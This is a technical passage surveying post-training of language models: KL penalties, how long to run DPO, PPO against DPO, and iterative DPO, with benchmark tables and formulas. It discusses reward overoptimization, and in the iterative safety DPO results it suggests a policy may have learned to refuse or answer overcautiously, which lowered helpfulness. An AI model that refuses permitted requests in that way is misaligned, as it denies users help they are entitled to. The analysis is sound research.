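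| Tülu 3, RLVR | Program checks | 0.001 to 0.1 | More drift usually lowered the average |
| Olmo 3 | Program checks and an LLM judge | 0 | No overoptimization reported |
| Rufus-Air, reasoning | Program checks | 0 | GPQA rose 5.3 points |
| Rufus-Air, search | LLM judge | 0.001 | Entropy rose less |

The effect of each coefficient in the table depends on the size of the rewards. Tülu 3 gave 10 points for a correct answer, so its 0.05 is equivalent to 0.005 with a reward of 1. Rufus-Air's search rewards ran up to 1, so its 0.001 is roughly equivalent to 0.01 in Tülu 3's units. With a reward of 1, the lowest value in Tülu 3's sweep would be 0.0001, which is close to no penalty. Some recipes are therefore more alike than the printed values suggest, and others less.

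The type of reward explains part of the pattern. A learned score has no fixed maximum, so the policy can keep raising it by moving farther from its starting point, while a program that checks answers gives no additional reward once they are correct. But this can't explain why Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 differ, since both used program checks. Olmo 3 also used an LLM judge, which should have made overoptimization more likely.

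The difference in prompts is a better explanation. Tülu 3's sweeps down to 0.001 used only GSM8K, with about 100,000 responses to 7,473 problems, or 13 passes through the data. The penalty measures divergence only on the training prompts, so a policy could stay close to the reference model on arithmetic and still change a good deal in conversation, which the reward didn't cover either. Olmo 3 trained on a mix of mathematics, code, instructions and chat, so its rewards discouraged some of the damage that would go unpenalized in a single-task run.

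Learning rate and starting model may have added to the difference. In Tülu 3's 70-billion-parameter runs, a lower learning rate alone seems to have prevented a large divergence. Rufus-Air's search stage had three times the learning rate of its reasoning stage, a noisier reward and fewer responses per step, and any of these could have caused the rise in entropy. Stronger starting models also need to change less during RL. The Olmo and Rufus-Air models had already learned to reason at length during SFT, whereas Tülu 3's had not.

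The evidence also differs in quality. Tülu 3 has the only sweep for checkable rewards that tracks average scores across many skills, and it supports keeping a penalty, at least for narrow training data. Ettinger and colleagues report on a much longer and more varied run, but they changed several things at once. For a learned reward, the evidence better supports keeping a penalty and tuning it against an independent measure of quality. For a broad mixture of checkable tasks, starting without a penalty is reasonable if the team watches for drops in performance outside the training prompts.

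The Olmo 3 release contains the data, code and checkpoints needed to test directly whether mixing the data limits the drift that the usual penalty doesn't measure. Runs with KL penalty coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01 could start from the same checkpoint, once with the full mixture of prompts and once with mathematics alone. The test would measure KL divergence on ordinary chat prompts as well as the training prompts.

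## How long to train with DPO

PPO applies its KL penalty to responses the policy generates during training. DPO never samples from the policy, so how far the policy moves depends on the learning rate, the number of preference pairs and the number of epochs (passes through those pairs), as well as β. Zephyr's best model came from three epochs of DPO. In Tülu 3's tests on the same preference dataset, three epochs did worse than one, and Olmo 3 trains for a single epoch.

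### Zephyr's three epochs

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from the pretrained Mistral 7B and used UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo, for SFT. A model trained on all of it made capitalization mistakes and opened answers to plain questions with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", so they filtered the set to about 200,000 conversations. They then ran DPO on one pair for each of UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts, with β = 0.1, a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 32 pairs per update, which made each epoch about 2,000 updates.

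| Training | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch of DPO, no SFT | 4.76 | 30.76 |
| One epoch of SFT | 6.64 | 85.65 |
| The same, then one epoch of SFT on UltraFeedback's top-rated responses | 6.19 | 78.54 |
| One epoch of SFT, then one of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07 |
| One epoch of SFT, then three of DPO | 7.34 | 90.60 |

The model that skipped SFT never learned the chat format, so after answering the question it kept generating the markers that open new turns. After SFT, the first epoch of DPO raised the MT-Bench score but added only 0.4 points on AlpacaEval, where each score has a standard error of more than a point. The second and third epochs together added 4.5 points on AlpacaEval, nearly three times the standard error of that difference.

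The model's accuracy on the training pairs was already perfect after one epoch of DPO. Tunstall and colleagues call this strong overfitting, and they were surprised that more training still improved both benchmarks. But when the SFT stage had lasted more than one epoch, longer DPO made the model worse.

GPT-4 rated the training pairs and judged both benchmarks, so part of the gain may reflect a closer fit to GPT-4's preferences. Tunstall and colleagues tested at most three epochs, so the experiment doesn't show when the gains would have stopped.

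Three epochs was a common choice at the time. The first *OLMo* (2024) report took its learning rate, β and number of epochs from Tülu 2. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) tested a narrower skill, whether a chatbot obeys an instruction to avoid a subject. Success rose from 65.6% to 80.2% after one epoch, then to 81.2% and 82.8% after the second and third. The developers kept the one-epoch model because they wanted it to stay useful for other conversations.

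### Tülu 3's tests on UltraFeedback

Lambert and colleagues trained an early Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint on UltraFeedback with several losses and settings, and compared the benchmark averages.

| Loss | β | Learning rate | Epochs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 57.3 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 56.1 |
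| Length-normalized DPO | 15 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 46.8 |
| Standard DPO | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| SimPO | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 52.9 |
| SimPO | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 51.8 |

SimPO leaves the reference model out of the loss and adds a target margin between the two responses. Length-normalized DPO keeps the reference model but divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, |y|:

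loss = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − (β/|y_l|) · log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Standard DPO sums the log-ratios of all the tokens, so tiny changes to each token can add up to a large total in a long response. The normalized loss averages them instead, which puts its β on a different scale. For a 250-token response, β = 5 multiplies the summed log-ratio by 5/250 = 0.02, compared with 0.1 in Zephyr's recipe. With a smaller multiplier, the policy has to move farther before a pair's loss becomes small, so for responses longer than 50 tokens, β = 5 constrains the policy less than Zephyr's 0.1.

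In one comparison that varied only the number of epochs, using length-normalized DPO at β = 5 and the higher learning rate, the model trained for three epochs scored 3.9 points below the model trained for one and 2.3 points below the SFT checkpoint. The 3.9-point gap is far larger than the seed noise that Lambert and colleagues measured in their 8-billion-parameter SFT runs.

A higher β limited the damage from three epochs, but at β = 15 the model only got back to its starting score. A learning rate five times lower preserved a small gain. The length-normalized runs all used the same batch size, so the learning rate times the number of epochs roughly measures how much training each run applied. Relative to the best run, three epochs amount to 0.6 at the low rate and 3 at the high rate. The score rises from 55.7 without DPO to 56.1 at 0.6 and 57.3 at 1, then falls to 53.4 at 3, much like the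 overoptimization curve.

The standard DPO run used Zephyr's β, learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, and ended half a point below the SFT checkpoint. Lambert and colleagues report no one-epoch run with standard DPO, so their results don't show whether performance peaked earlier.

### Why training accuracy says little

DPO's training accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. It depends only on how the policy ranks two responses, usually written by other models, that it may never produce itself. A benchmark, by contrast, scores what the policy does produce. Rafailov and colleagues compared the implicit reward's accuracy with the win rate of the policy's own summaries. For DPO, they found little or no relationship, and the training loss predicted win rate no better.

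Pairs that already count as correct still contribute to DPO updates. A pair counts as correct when its margin m, which is β times the difference between its two log-ratios, is positive. Its influence on the next update is proportional to 1 − σ(m), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.27 at 1, and 0.05 at 3. Zephyr's second and third epochs could therefore keep changing the policy after accuracy had reached its maximum.

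Loss on held-out pairs can reveal memorization. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) reports a DPO run in which a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 with 20% label noise. From the fourth epoch to the eighth, the training loss fell from 0.328 to 0.114 while the held-out loss rose from 0.682 to 0.734. By the eighth epoch, confident errors had pushed the held-out loss above 0.693, the loss of a model that gives every pair even odds.

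Validation loss is still a poor way to choose a policy. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, across a grid of learning rates and values of β. They scored each setting from 0 (the best result in the grid) to 1 (the worst). The settings with the lowest validation loss averaged 0.62 on chat benchmarks and 0.50 on benchmarks with fixed answers.

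### Why the chosen responses become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of both chosen and rejected responses, although its name suggests that it raises the probability of chosen ones. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks the average log-probability of each kind of response while GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, trains on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF.

| Epoch | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
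|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The loss depends only on the gap, so it kept falling while the chosen responses became less likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both averages fall on test pairs too, and links this to pairs whose two responses are similar. Similar responses share many tokens and much of their meaning, so it is hard to lower the probability of one without affecting the other.

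Part of the fall is harmless. *From r to Q* (2024) considers the common case in which the reference model has already had SFT on the chosen responses. If that training worked perfectly, the chosen responses in the data look like samples from the reference model, and the average log-ratio over them is

E[log π(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

Any movement away from the reference model therefore lowers this average. Suppose the reference model answers the flour question with just "750 g" half the time and a worked solution the other half, and the chosen responses have the same mixture. If DPO shifts the policy to 20% bare answers and 80% worked ones, the average log-ratio is 0.5 · log(0.2/0.5) + 0.5 · log(0.8/0.5), or −0.22. The average falls even though the policy still gives only answers that appear among the chosen responses. Without SFT on the chosen responses, *From r to Q*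 finds no clear trend in the average. Zephyr's SFT data came from a different source than its preference pairs, so the argument applies to it only loosely.

In the harmful case, the lost probability goes to responses outside the preference data, and the DPO loss does not prevent this. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports measuring such a shift. Rafailov and colleagues reproduced it in a toy problem, where a small network made a sequence of three-way choices and the data contained a single preference between two sequences. They first trained the network on the preferred sequence, as in SFT. During DPO, both sequences in the pair lost probability, and some sequences outside the data gained a substantial share.

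### Overoptimization measured in DPO

Rafailov and colleagues then measured how the balance between useful and harmful movement changes as a policy drifts. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data, at seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. They saved four checkpoints during each one-epoch run.

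Most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with a small β reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the epoch, then declined as the KL divergence grew. DPO can therefore overoptimize before training repeats any preference pair. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter models reached much higher KL divergences, and their win rates began to fall almost immediately.

Gao's formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of the divergence, fitted about as well as Gao's formula, so the data are better evidence for a hump than for any exact formula. Win rate showed the same hump when plotted against the fall in the chosen responses' probability, as it tended to improve with some fall and decline with a larger one.

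Rafailov and colleagues also tested two related losses. SLiC uses max(0, 1 − z), where z is the margin, so its loss is zero once the margin reaches 1. IPO uses (z − 1)², which also penalizes margins above 1. SLiC overoptimized much as DPO did. IPO drifted less at the same β, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with it showed little or no decline.

### The closest repetition of Zephyr's test

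Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) nearly repeated Zephyr's experiment in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They ran standard DPO on a public Zephyr SFT checkpoint, using UltraFeedback and β = 0.1. After every epoch, Llama 3 70B judged the model's AlpacaEval 2 answers against those of the SFT checkpoint. The model's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. The other starting models they tested showed the same pattern, including Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model.

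This decline is compatible with Zephyr's result, because Zephyr's training stopped at three epochs and may have ended before a decline began. The two runs can't be compared epoch by epoch, though, because Barla and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Their learning rate was 20 times Zephyr's and their batch size was twice as large. LoRA learning rates aren't comparable to those for full training, so their runs may have changed the policy faster or more slowly than Zephyr's.

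Their remedy, PEPO, splits the preference data into parts and trains a separate policy on each. When generating text, it gives each token the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A response that only one policy makes too likely therefore stays unlikely. With two or three policies, win rates rose and then leveled off instead of dropping. Some of that stability may come from lighter training, since each of three policies gets only a third as many updates per epoch.

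### Why the results differ

The choice of benchmarks explains some of the disagreement. Zephyr's epoch counts are based on two chat benchmarks, while only one of the twelve scores in Tülu 3's average measures chat. If longer training raised that score by 10 points and lowered each of the others by 1, the average would fall slightly. But more training can't be generally good for chat and bad for everything else. Barla and colleagues saw a chat score decline with enough training, and in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 runs, Mahadik and colleagues found that the best learning rate was lower for chat (4 × 10⁻⁷) than for benchmarks with fixed answers (2 × 10⁻⁶).

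The starting model probably matters more. Zephyr's starting model had one epoch of SFT on general conversation, so it had much to gain from UltraFeedback. Tülu 3's checkpoint had already learned mathematics, coding and instruction-following from a broad SFT mixture, and training on UltraFeedback could easily erode those skills. Longer DPO also hurt Zephyr when its SFT stage was longer, which supports this reading.

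The choice of loss function accounts for much of the size of Tülu 3's decline. The drop to 53.4 came from length-normalized DPO at a β that is loose for long responses, while three epochs of standard DPO at Zephyr's settings lowered the score by only half a point. Zephyr's clear gain on chat therefore has to be reconciled with a roughly neutral result on a broad average, which is much easier than reconciling it with a collapse.

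The number of epochs has to be set together with the learning rate and the data. When Lambert and colleagues tuned the 70-billion-parameter model, it scored 72.7 with one preference mixture at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 71.2 at 2 × 10⁻⁷. With their final mixture, it scored 71.1 at the higher rate and 74.4 at the lower one. Mahadik and colleagues found a similar reversal between UltraFeedback and the Olmo 3 preference data. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the setting that worked best on the Olmo 3 data was the worst of the nine on UltraFeedback, where the highest learning rates did better. The UltraFeedback runs had about 480 updates, compared with about 2,000 on the Olmo 3 data, so a higher rate may partly have made up for a shorter run.

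The choice of training settings can decide whether DPO helps at all. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the policy from the best setting had an estimated 73% win rate against the SFT checkpoint, based on chat ratings, while policies from the worst settings ranked below the checkpoint. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences between settings are uncertain.

### One epoch, with dataset size as the control

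Lambert and colleagues chose length-normalized DPO for one epoch at β = 5. The final 8-billion-parameter run took about 2,100 updates with a batch size of 128. Their best UltraFeedback run took about as many updates on a quarter as much data.

Ettinger and colleagues also train for one epoch, but they vary the number of pairs and the learning rate, then choose among the resulting models by benchmark scores and by trying them out. They treat dataset size as a form of early stopping, after finding in their data-mixing experiments that stopping early was important. Halving the data halves the number of updates, and the policy still sees each pair only once. If the learning rate declines over the run, as in Tülu 3, using a smaller dataset also lets the decline finish, whereas cutting off a longer run would not.

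One epoch of DPO on about 260,000 pairs raised 18 of the 20 scores that Ettinger and colleagues report for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model. The chat benchmark AlpacaEval rose from 21.8 to 43.3 and the math benchmark MATH from 65.1 to 79.6, while two coding scores fell by about a point or less. The 32-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9, so a stopping point that works well for the average score can be too late for one skill.

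Using dataset size this way makes the sweep harder to interpret, because a larger dataset brings both more updates and more varied pairs. If scores fall as pairs are added, the policy may have moved too far, or the added pairs may be worse than the earlier ones. Varying the learning rate at each size, as Ettinger and colleagues do, helps separate these explanations, because a lower rate should restore the scores only if the policy had moved too far.

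## Fresh responses and repeated rounds: PPO, on-policy pairs and online DPO

In most of the DPO runs described so far, other models had written the responses before training began. PPO trains on responses the policy has just written, called on-policy data. In online or iterative DPO, the policy writes new responses, a reward model or judge turns them into preference pairs, and DPO trains on the pairs. Generating responses takes far more compute than reading stored text, and the open studies disagree about whether the extra compute is worthwhile. Two 2024 studies found PPO better than DPO, while the Tülu 3 team found it slightly worse.

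### What pairs from other models leave open

Suppose a policy answers the flour question with "750 g" 60% of the time, "about 700 g" 38% of the time, and a correct answer padded with headings and baking tips 2% of the time. A stored pair might rank "750 g" above "120 g", which this policy almost never writes. DPO can reduce its loss on that pair just by making "120 g" even rarer, and users would see the same answers as before, including "about 700 g".

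Training on fresh samples can correct mistakes the policy currently makes. If the policy writes eight responses, there is a 98% chance that they include both a "750 g" and an "about 700 g", so a reward model that can tell them apart will train the policy away from the wrong one. But fresh samples can also reinforce the reward model's own errors. If the reward model overrates headings, the padded answer wins whenever it is sampled. The policy writes that answer only 2% of the time, but it appears in 15% of batches of eight and so makes up 15% of the chosen responses.

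*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* proves that, for a given set of pairs, every policy that PPO's objective yields with a best-fitting reward model also minimizes the DPO loss, but the DPO loss can also be minimized by policies that PPO's objective does not yield. Its example resembles the earlier one with three responses, in which DPO could put nearly all its probability on a response C that no rater saw. In the paper's example, the reference model gives C zero probability, so the KL penalty for writing C would be infinite and PPO cannot end at such a policy.

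A real reference model gives every response some probability, so PPO's KL penalty discourages unlikely responses but doesn't rule them out. If the reference model writes C once in 10,000 times and β is 0.05, a reward model that overrates C by half a point would still make C the most common answer.

The paper also reports results for both methods on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses to each. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also scored some unseen responses too high, but the KL penalty kept PPO from moving toward them.

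### PPO and DPO on the same preference data

Ivison and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. For each of five datasets, they trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 SFT model with DPO and, separately, with PPO. The PPO runs used prompts from the dataset and a reward model trained on its pairs. Each dataset had at most 60,908 pairs. The SFT model averaged 56.8 across six benchmark categories, with 45.1 for coding and 56.6 for truthfulness.

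| Preference data | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Coding, DPO | Coding, PPO | Truthfulness, DPO | Truthfulness, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 | 46.4 | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 45.9 | 46.4 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 44.2 | 45.9 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 68.1 | 60.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 45.9 | 47.7 | 69.3 | 71.5 |

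PPO had a higher average than DPO every time, by 0.7 points overall, and the difference was barely statistically significant in a paired test. The choice of dataset mattered much more, with DPO averages differing by up to 6.3 points across datasets.

DPO and PPO differ more clearly in their coding scores than in their averages. DPO lowered coding below the SFT model's score on three of the five datasets, while PPO never did. On Nectar, DPO lost six points in coding and gained 11.5 in truthfulness, while PPO's scores changed by 0.5 and 3.5 points respectively. DPO may simply have moved the policy farther, causing both larger gains and larger losses. Ivison and colleagues trained DPO for three epochs and PPO for one, and their reported DPO sweep covered β and the learning rate but not the number of epochs.

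They repeated the test on Llama 3 8B. The paper describes DPO as the better method there, but two of the three PPO runs scored higher. The model scored 61.3 after SFT and 64.1 after DPO. PPO reached 64.9 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one. A third PPO run, which added mathematics and coding prompts to UltraFeedback's, fell to 58.9.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* found larger gaps. On the HH-RLHF dialogues, with Llama 2 7B, a reward model not used in training scored the SFT model's responses at 0.532, DPO's at 0.611 and PPO's at 0.718. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%. On competitive programming, PPO's reward was 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. Iterative DPO used the same tests to build its pairs for the APPS problems.

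| Model and test | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B, APPS introductory | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| Code Llama 13B, APPS introductory | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| Code Llama 34B, APPS introductory | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| Code Llama 34B, CodeContest | 15.2 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

PPO did not outperform the SFT model at 7 billion parameters, but it did at larger sizes, and its lead grew with model size. Ordinary DPO, trained on correct and incorrect programs from the CodeContest dataset, scored zero and often produced meaningless code.

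The way the pairs were built may explain part of iterative DPO's failure. For each APPS problem, the base model wrote five programs, which were sorted by whether they passed the tests. When all five failed, as they often did, a correct solution from the dataset became the chosen response. The policy would not have written these solutions itself, so on the hardest problems only the rejected programs were on-policy. These results also provide little evidence about overoptimization of a learned reward, because passing the tests is close to the real goal.

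In the third comparison, the later Tülu 3 test already described, Lambert and colleagues found PPO's average slightly below DPO's. PPO ran seven times as long on twice as many machines, using roughly 14 times as much computing. The team had not tuned the reward model, and it had built the preference mixture during earlier DPO experiments, so the data suited DPO.

Tuning could account for much of the disagreement. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* focused its ablations on PPO's batch size, normalization and reference model, whereas the Tülu 3 team worked on DPO's loss, data and learning rate. The DPO baselines also differ, because Tülu 3 used one epoch of length-normalized DPO after finding that three epochs made results worse. That much tuning of DPO could easily erase the 0.7-point advantage for PPO that Ivison and colleagues measured, but probably not the double-digit gap on CodeContest.

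PPO takes longer than DPO mainly because it has to sample new responses during training. Sampling took more than 95% of PPO training time in the experiments by Ivison and colleagues, where a PPO run on UltraFeedback's prompts lasted about three days on 256 of Google's TPU chips and a DPO run lasted nine hours. Generating 512 responses at a time instead of 64 cut a PPO run from 60 hours to 12, but the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. Later updates in each large batch trained on text from a slightly older policy, so even slightly stale responses seem to hurt performance, though such a small gap between single runs is weak evidence.

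### Putting the SFT model's own responses into the pairs

DPO can get some of the benefit of fresh samples without a reward model if one response in a pair comes from the model about to be trained. Lambert and colleagues tested this with three versions of a dataset built on the same SFT prompts. In the first version, models other than the 8-billion-parameter SFT model wrote every response. In the second, the SFT model wrote one response in each pair and another model wrote the other. The third mixed pairs from the first two so that every model, including the SFT model, contributed equally. Including the SFT model's responses gave a better average after DPO than the first, fully off-policy version.

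The strict version may have the same weakness as delta pairs from only two generators. The SFT model appears in every pair, so its style alone can help predict the label. A mixture makes this style cue less useful.

The final datasets contain little on-policy data. Only 19,444 of the 8-billion-parameter model's pairs, about 7%, include an on-policy response. These responses are on-policy only at the start of training, because each update changes the policy that generated them.

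### Repeating DPO on new samples

To keep the pairs current, a pipeline has to go back and sample again. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses "iterative RLHF" for a schedule that collects a large batch of new comparisons between updates of the policy, because updating a language model after every single comparison would be too expensive. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, turned this schedule into an open pipeline for Llama 3 8B. After SFT, each round went as follows:

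1. The current policy writes several responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, half of them at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7. (The paper gives the number of responses as 8 in one place and 16 in another.)
2. A reward model, which stays the same throughout, scores every response.
3. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. Prompts where the two are identical drop out.
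4. DPO trains for two epochs with β = 0.1, starting from the previous round's policy.
5. The new policy writes the responses for the next round.

Three rounds used 60,000 prompts. Pairing the best and worst of eight responses gives a wide gap in score while keeping both close to what the policy normally generates. The KL divergence between the best-of-eight distribution and the policy is at most 1.2. Dong and colleagues contrast this with a published PPO run at Anthropic in which the average ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the starting policy's passed e^25, about 70 billion. A dataset collected at the start can't cover the text that a policy generates after moving so far.

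Several safeguards limit the damage from a flawed reward model. The reference model in the DPO loss is always the original SFT model, so every round penalizes drift from the same starting point. The reward model was trained on a broad mixture of public preference data, and its scores correlated only weakly with response length when there were eight or more responses per prompt (0.06, against 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, an older reward model). The pipeline can also subtract a length penalty from each score before ranking the responses, and it uses a validation set to choose which round's policy to keep.

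Dong and colleagues found that starting each round from the previous policy, instead of from the SFT model, halved the training time with no visible loss. One would expect this saving if each round trained only on its own new pairs, because three rounds would then use three batches, compared with 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 for a pipeline that starts over each round on all the pairs collected so far.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | HumanEval |
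|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.2 | 5.6 | 74.2 | 65.2 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 | 79.8 | 63.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 29.1 | 80.7 | 64.6 |
| Iterative DPO with UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 | 78.9 | 63.7 |

Three rounds of iterative DPO scored about nine points higher than offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and about seven higher on Arena-Hard, with no loss on grade-school mathematics or coding. Both chat benchmarks use a GPT-4 judge, and the reward model was trained partly on GPT-4's labels, so some of the gain may be closer agreement with GPT-4. The iterative version used reward-model labels as well as fresh responses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fresh responses.

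In the last row, where UltraRM-13B chose the pairs, the same procedure did worse than offline DPO on one chat benchmark and better on the other. Training loss was lower with UltraRM-13B, which Dong and colleagues take as a sign that its preferences were simpler and easier to learn. The benefit of resampling from the policy therefore depended on the quality of the reward model's preferences.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* has the best evidence of gains from round to round. It trained a Llama 2 7B model to put safety before helpfulness, starting with SFT on safe responses. In each round, the model wrote new answers, a learned reward model labeled them, and DPO trained the model on the result. Models not used in training then scored the outcome. Helpfulness is relative to Beaver, a public safety-trained model, and lower harm scores are better.

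| Training | Safe responses (%) | Harm score | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the dataset's own pairs | 71.8 | −3.50 | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7 | −5.23 | −3.22 |
| Round 2 | 99.7 | −8.83 | −3.27 |
| Round 3 | 99.9 | −10.21 | −3.26 |
| Round 4 | 99.9 | −11.07 | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.6 | −12.33 | +4.47 |

Nearly all of the improvement in the safety rate came in the first two rounds, which left no room for further gains. Helpfulness dropped in round 1 and hardly recovered, and PPO ended more than seven points ahead on it. A policy that had learned to refuse or to answer very cautiously would produce this pattern, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm that explanation.

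The same experiments show that the mismatch between the starting model and the preference data matters even without new samples. DPO on the dataset's pairs gave a safety rate of 55.4% when the starting model's SFT had used unrelated general instructions. Adding SFT on safe responses from the preference dataset raised that to 71.8%. The mismatch can therefore be reduced either by sampling new responses from the policy or by first fine-tuning the policy on responses from the dataset.

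### Online and offline training at the same distance

None of these comparisons controls for how far the policy moved. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) did so in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using the framework of Gao and colleagues with KL divergence as a budget. They used the IPO loss throughout and changed only where the responses came from. The offline runs used responses from a fixed dataset, while the online runs sampled them from the current policy and labeled them with a preference model trained on that dataset. They then used a separate "golden" preference model to compare each policy with a fixed baseline.

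It isn't obvious that online training should work better here, because the labels on fresh responses come from a model trained only on the original pairs. In a game or a robotics task, by contrast, a fresh attempt provides new information from the world.

On all four datasets (Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and Chatbot Arena), both online and offline training improved performance and then reduced it as KL divergence grew, but the online policies generally did better at the same divergence and reached a higher peak. The margin was large for summaries and helpfulness and small for the other two. If anything, the comparison favored offline training, because Tang and colleagues pooled the results of an offline hyperparameter sweep but used one fixed setting online.

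They then tried to explain the gap, but neither the narrower coverage of the offline data nor the lower quality of its responses convincingly accounted for it. Larger policies did not close it, and neither did a loss that doesn't compare responses in pairs. The offline policies were better than the online ones at picking the preferred response in a pair, but they wrote worse responses. This fits the finding by Rafailov and colleagues that DPO's accuracy on pairs is a poor predictor of the quality of what it generates.

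One change to the offline data, generating responses close to the starting policy's own, did help. This result is in the same direction as the Tülu 3 ablation and suggests that the main factor is whether the training text resembles what the policy writes. Tang and colleagues caution that they did not use state-of-the-art models. They also used IPO, which drifted less than DPO in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, so the size of the gap for DPO is uncertain.

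### Why Olmo 3 and Rufus-Air made opposite choices

Olmo 3 departs from this advice. Its preference data consist mainly of other models' responses, many of them in delta pairs from a strong and a weak model. Ettinger and colleagues wanted preference training to extend the policy's reasoning beyond what SFT could give it, and to prepare it for reinforcement learning. On-policy pairs are poorly suited to the first goal because they can make the policy's better answers more common but can't supply a good one when all eight samples fail. A strong outside model can show a solution that the policy would not have found, and pairing it with a weak model gives a large gap in quality without a judge.

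Off-policy pairs also do less harm when reinforcement learning follows DPO, as it does in Olmo 3. The reinforcement learning stage trains on the policy's own responses, so it can correct some of what DPO did to answers outside the preference data. Tang and colleagues measured preference training as the last step. The two findings therefore conflict less than they seem to, although it would take a run of Olmo 3 with some on-policy pairs in the DPO stage to show whether leaving them out made the model worse.

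For Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues skipped DPO and used reinforcement learning in all seven stages after SFT. The final stage used a learned reward model and raised the win rate on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%. Reinforcement learning suited the recipe partly because it needs only prompts and a way to score answers, and the team worked without new human annotation or a teacher model of its own. Most stages also kept only prompts that the policy solved some of the time, and identifying those requires sampling from the policy. In the stages that train the model to use tools, each step depends on what the previous action returned, so a stored conversation soon stops matching what the policy would have done.

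These are reasons to expect reinforcement learning to suit the recipe, but they do not prove that it beat DPO. The stagewise scores compare each checkpoint with the previous one, so they measure what reinforcement learning added, not what DPO would have added from the same starting point.

### When another round does harm

New rounds with a fixed reward model add responses but no new judgments. In the analysis by Aouad and colleagues, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model limits how much the policy can really improve. Sampling another 20,000 prompts and scoring the responses with the same model doesn't change that number. Early rounds can still bring the policy closer to the limit, but later ones mostly move it further from the SFT model and increase its exposure to the reward model's errors.

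How fast the errors build up depends on the reference model. By the exact solution of the penalized objective, each round multiplies a response's odds by e^(b/β) if the reward model overrates it by b points. With the SFT model as a permanent reference, as in *RLHF Workflow*, the factor applies once, however many rounds follow. If each round's policy becomes the next round's reference, as in the safety experiments, the factors multiply:

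odds after T rounds = starting odds × e^(T · b/β)

Suppose a habit appears in 2% of the SFT model's answers and is overrated by 0.1 points, with β = 0.1. With a fixed reference, the habit can grow to about 5%. With a moving reference, it reaches 53% after four rounds. A moving reference compounds real improvements in the same way.

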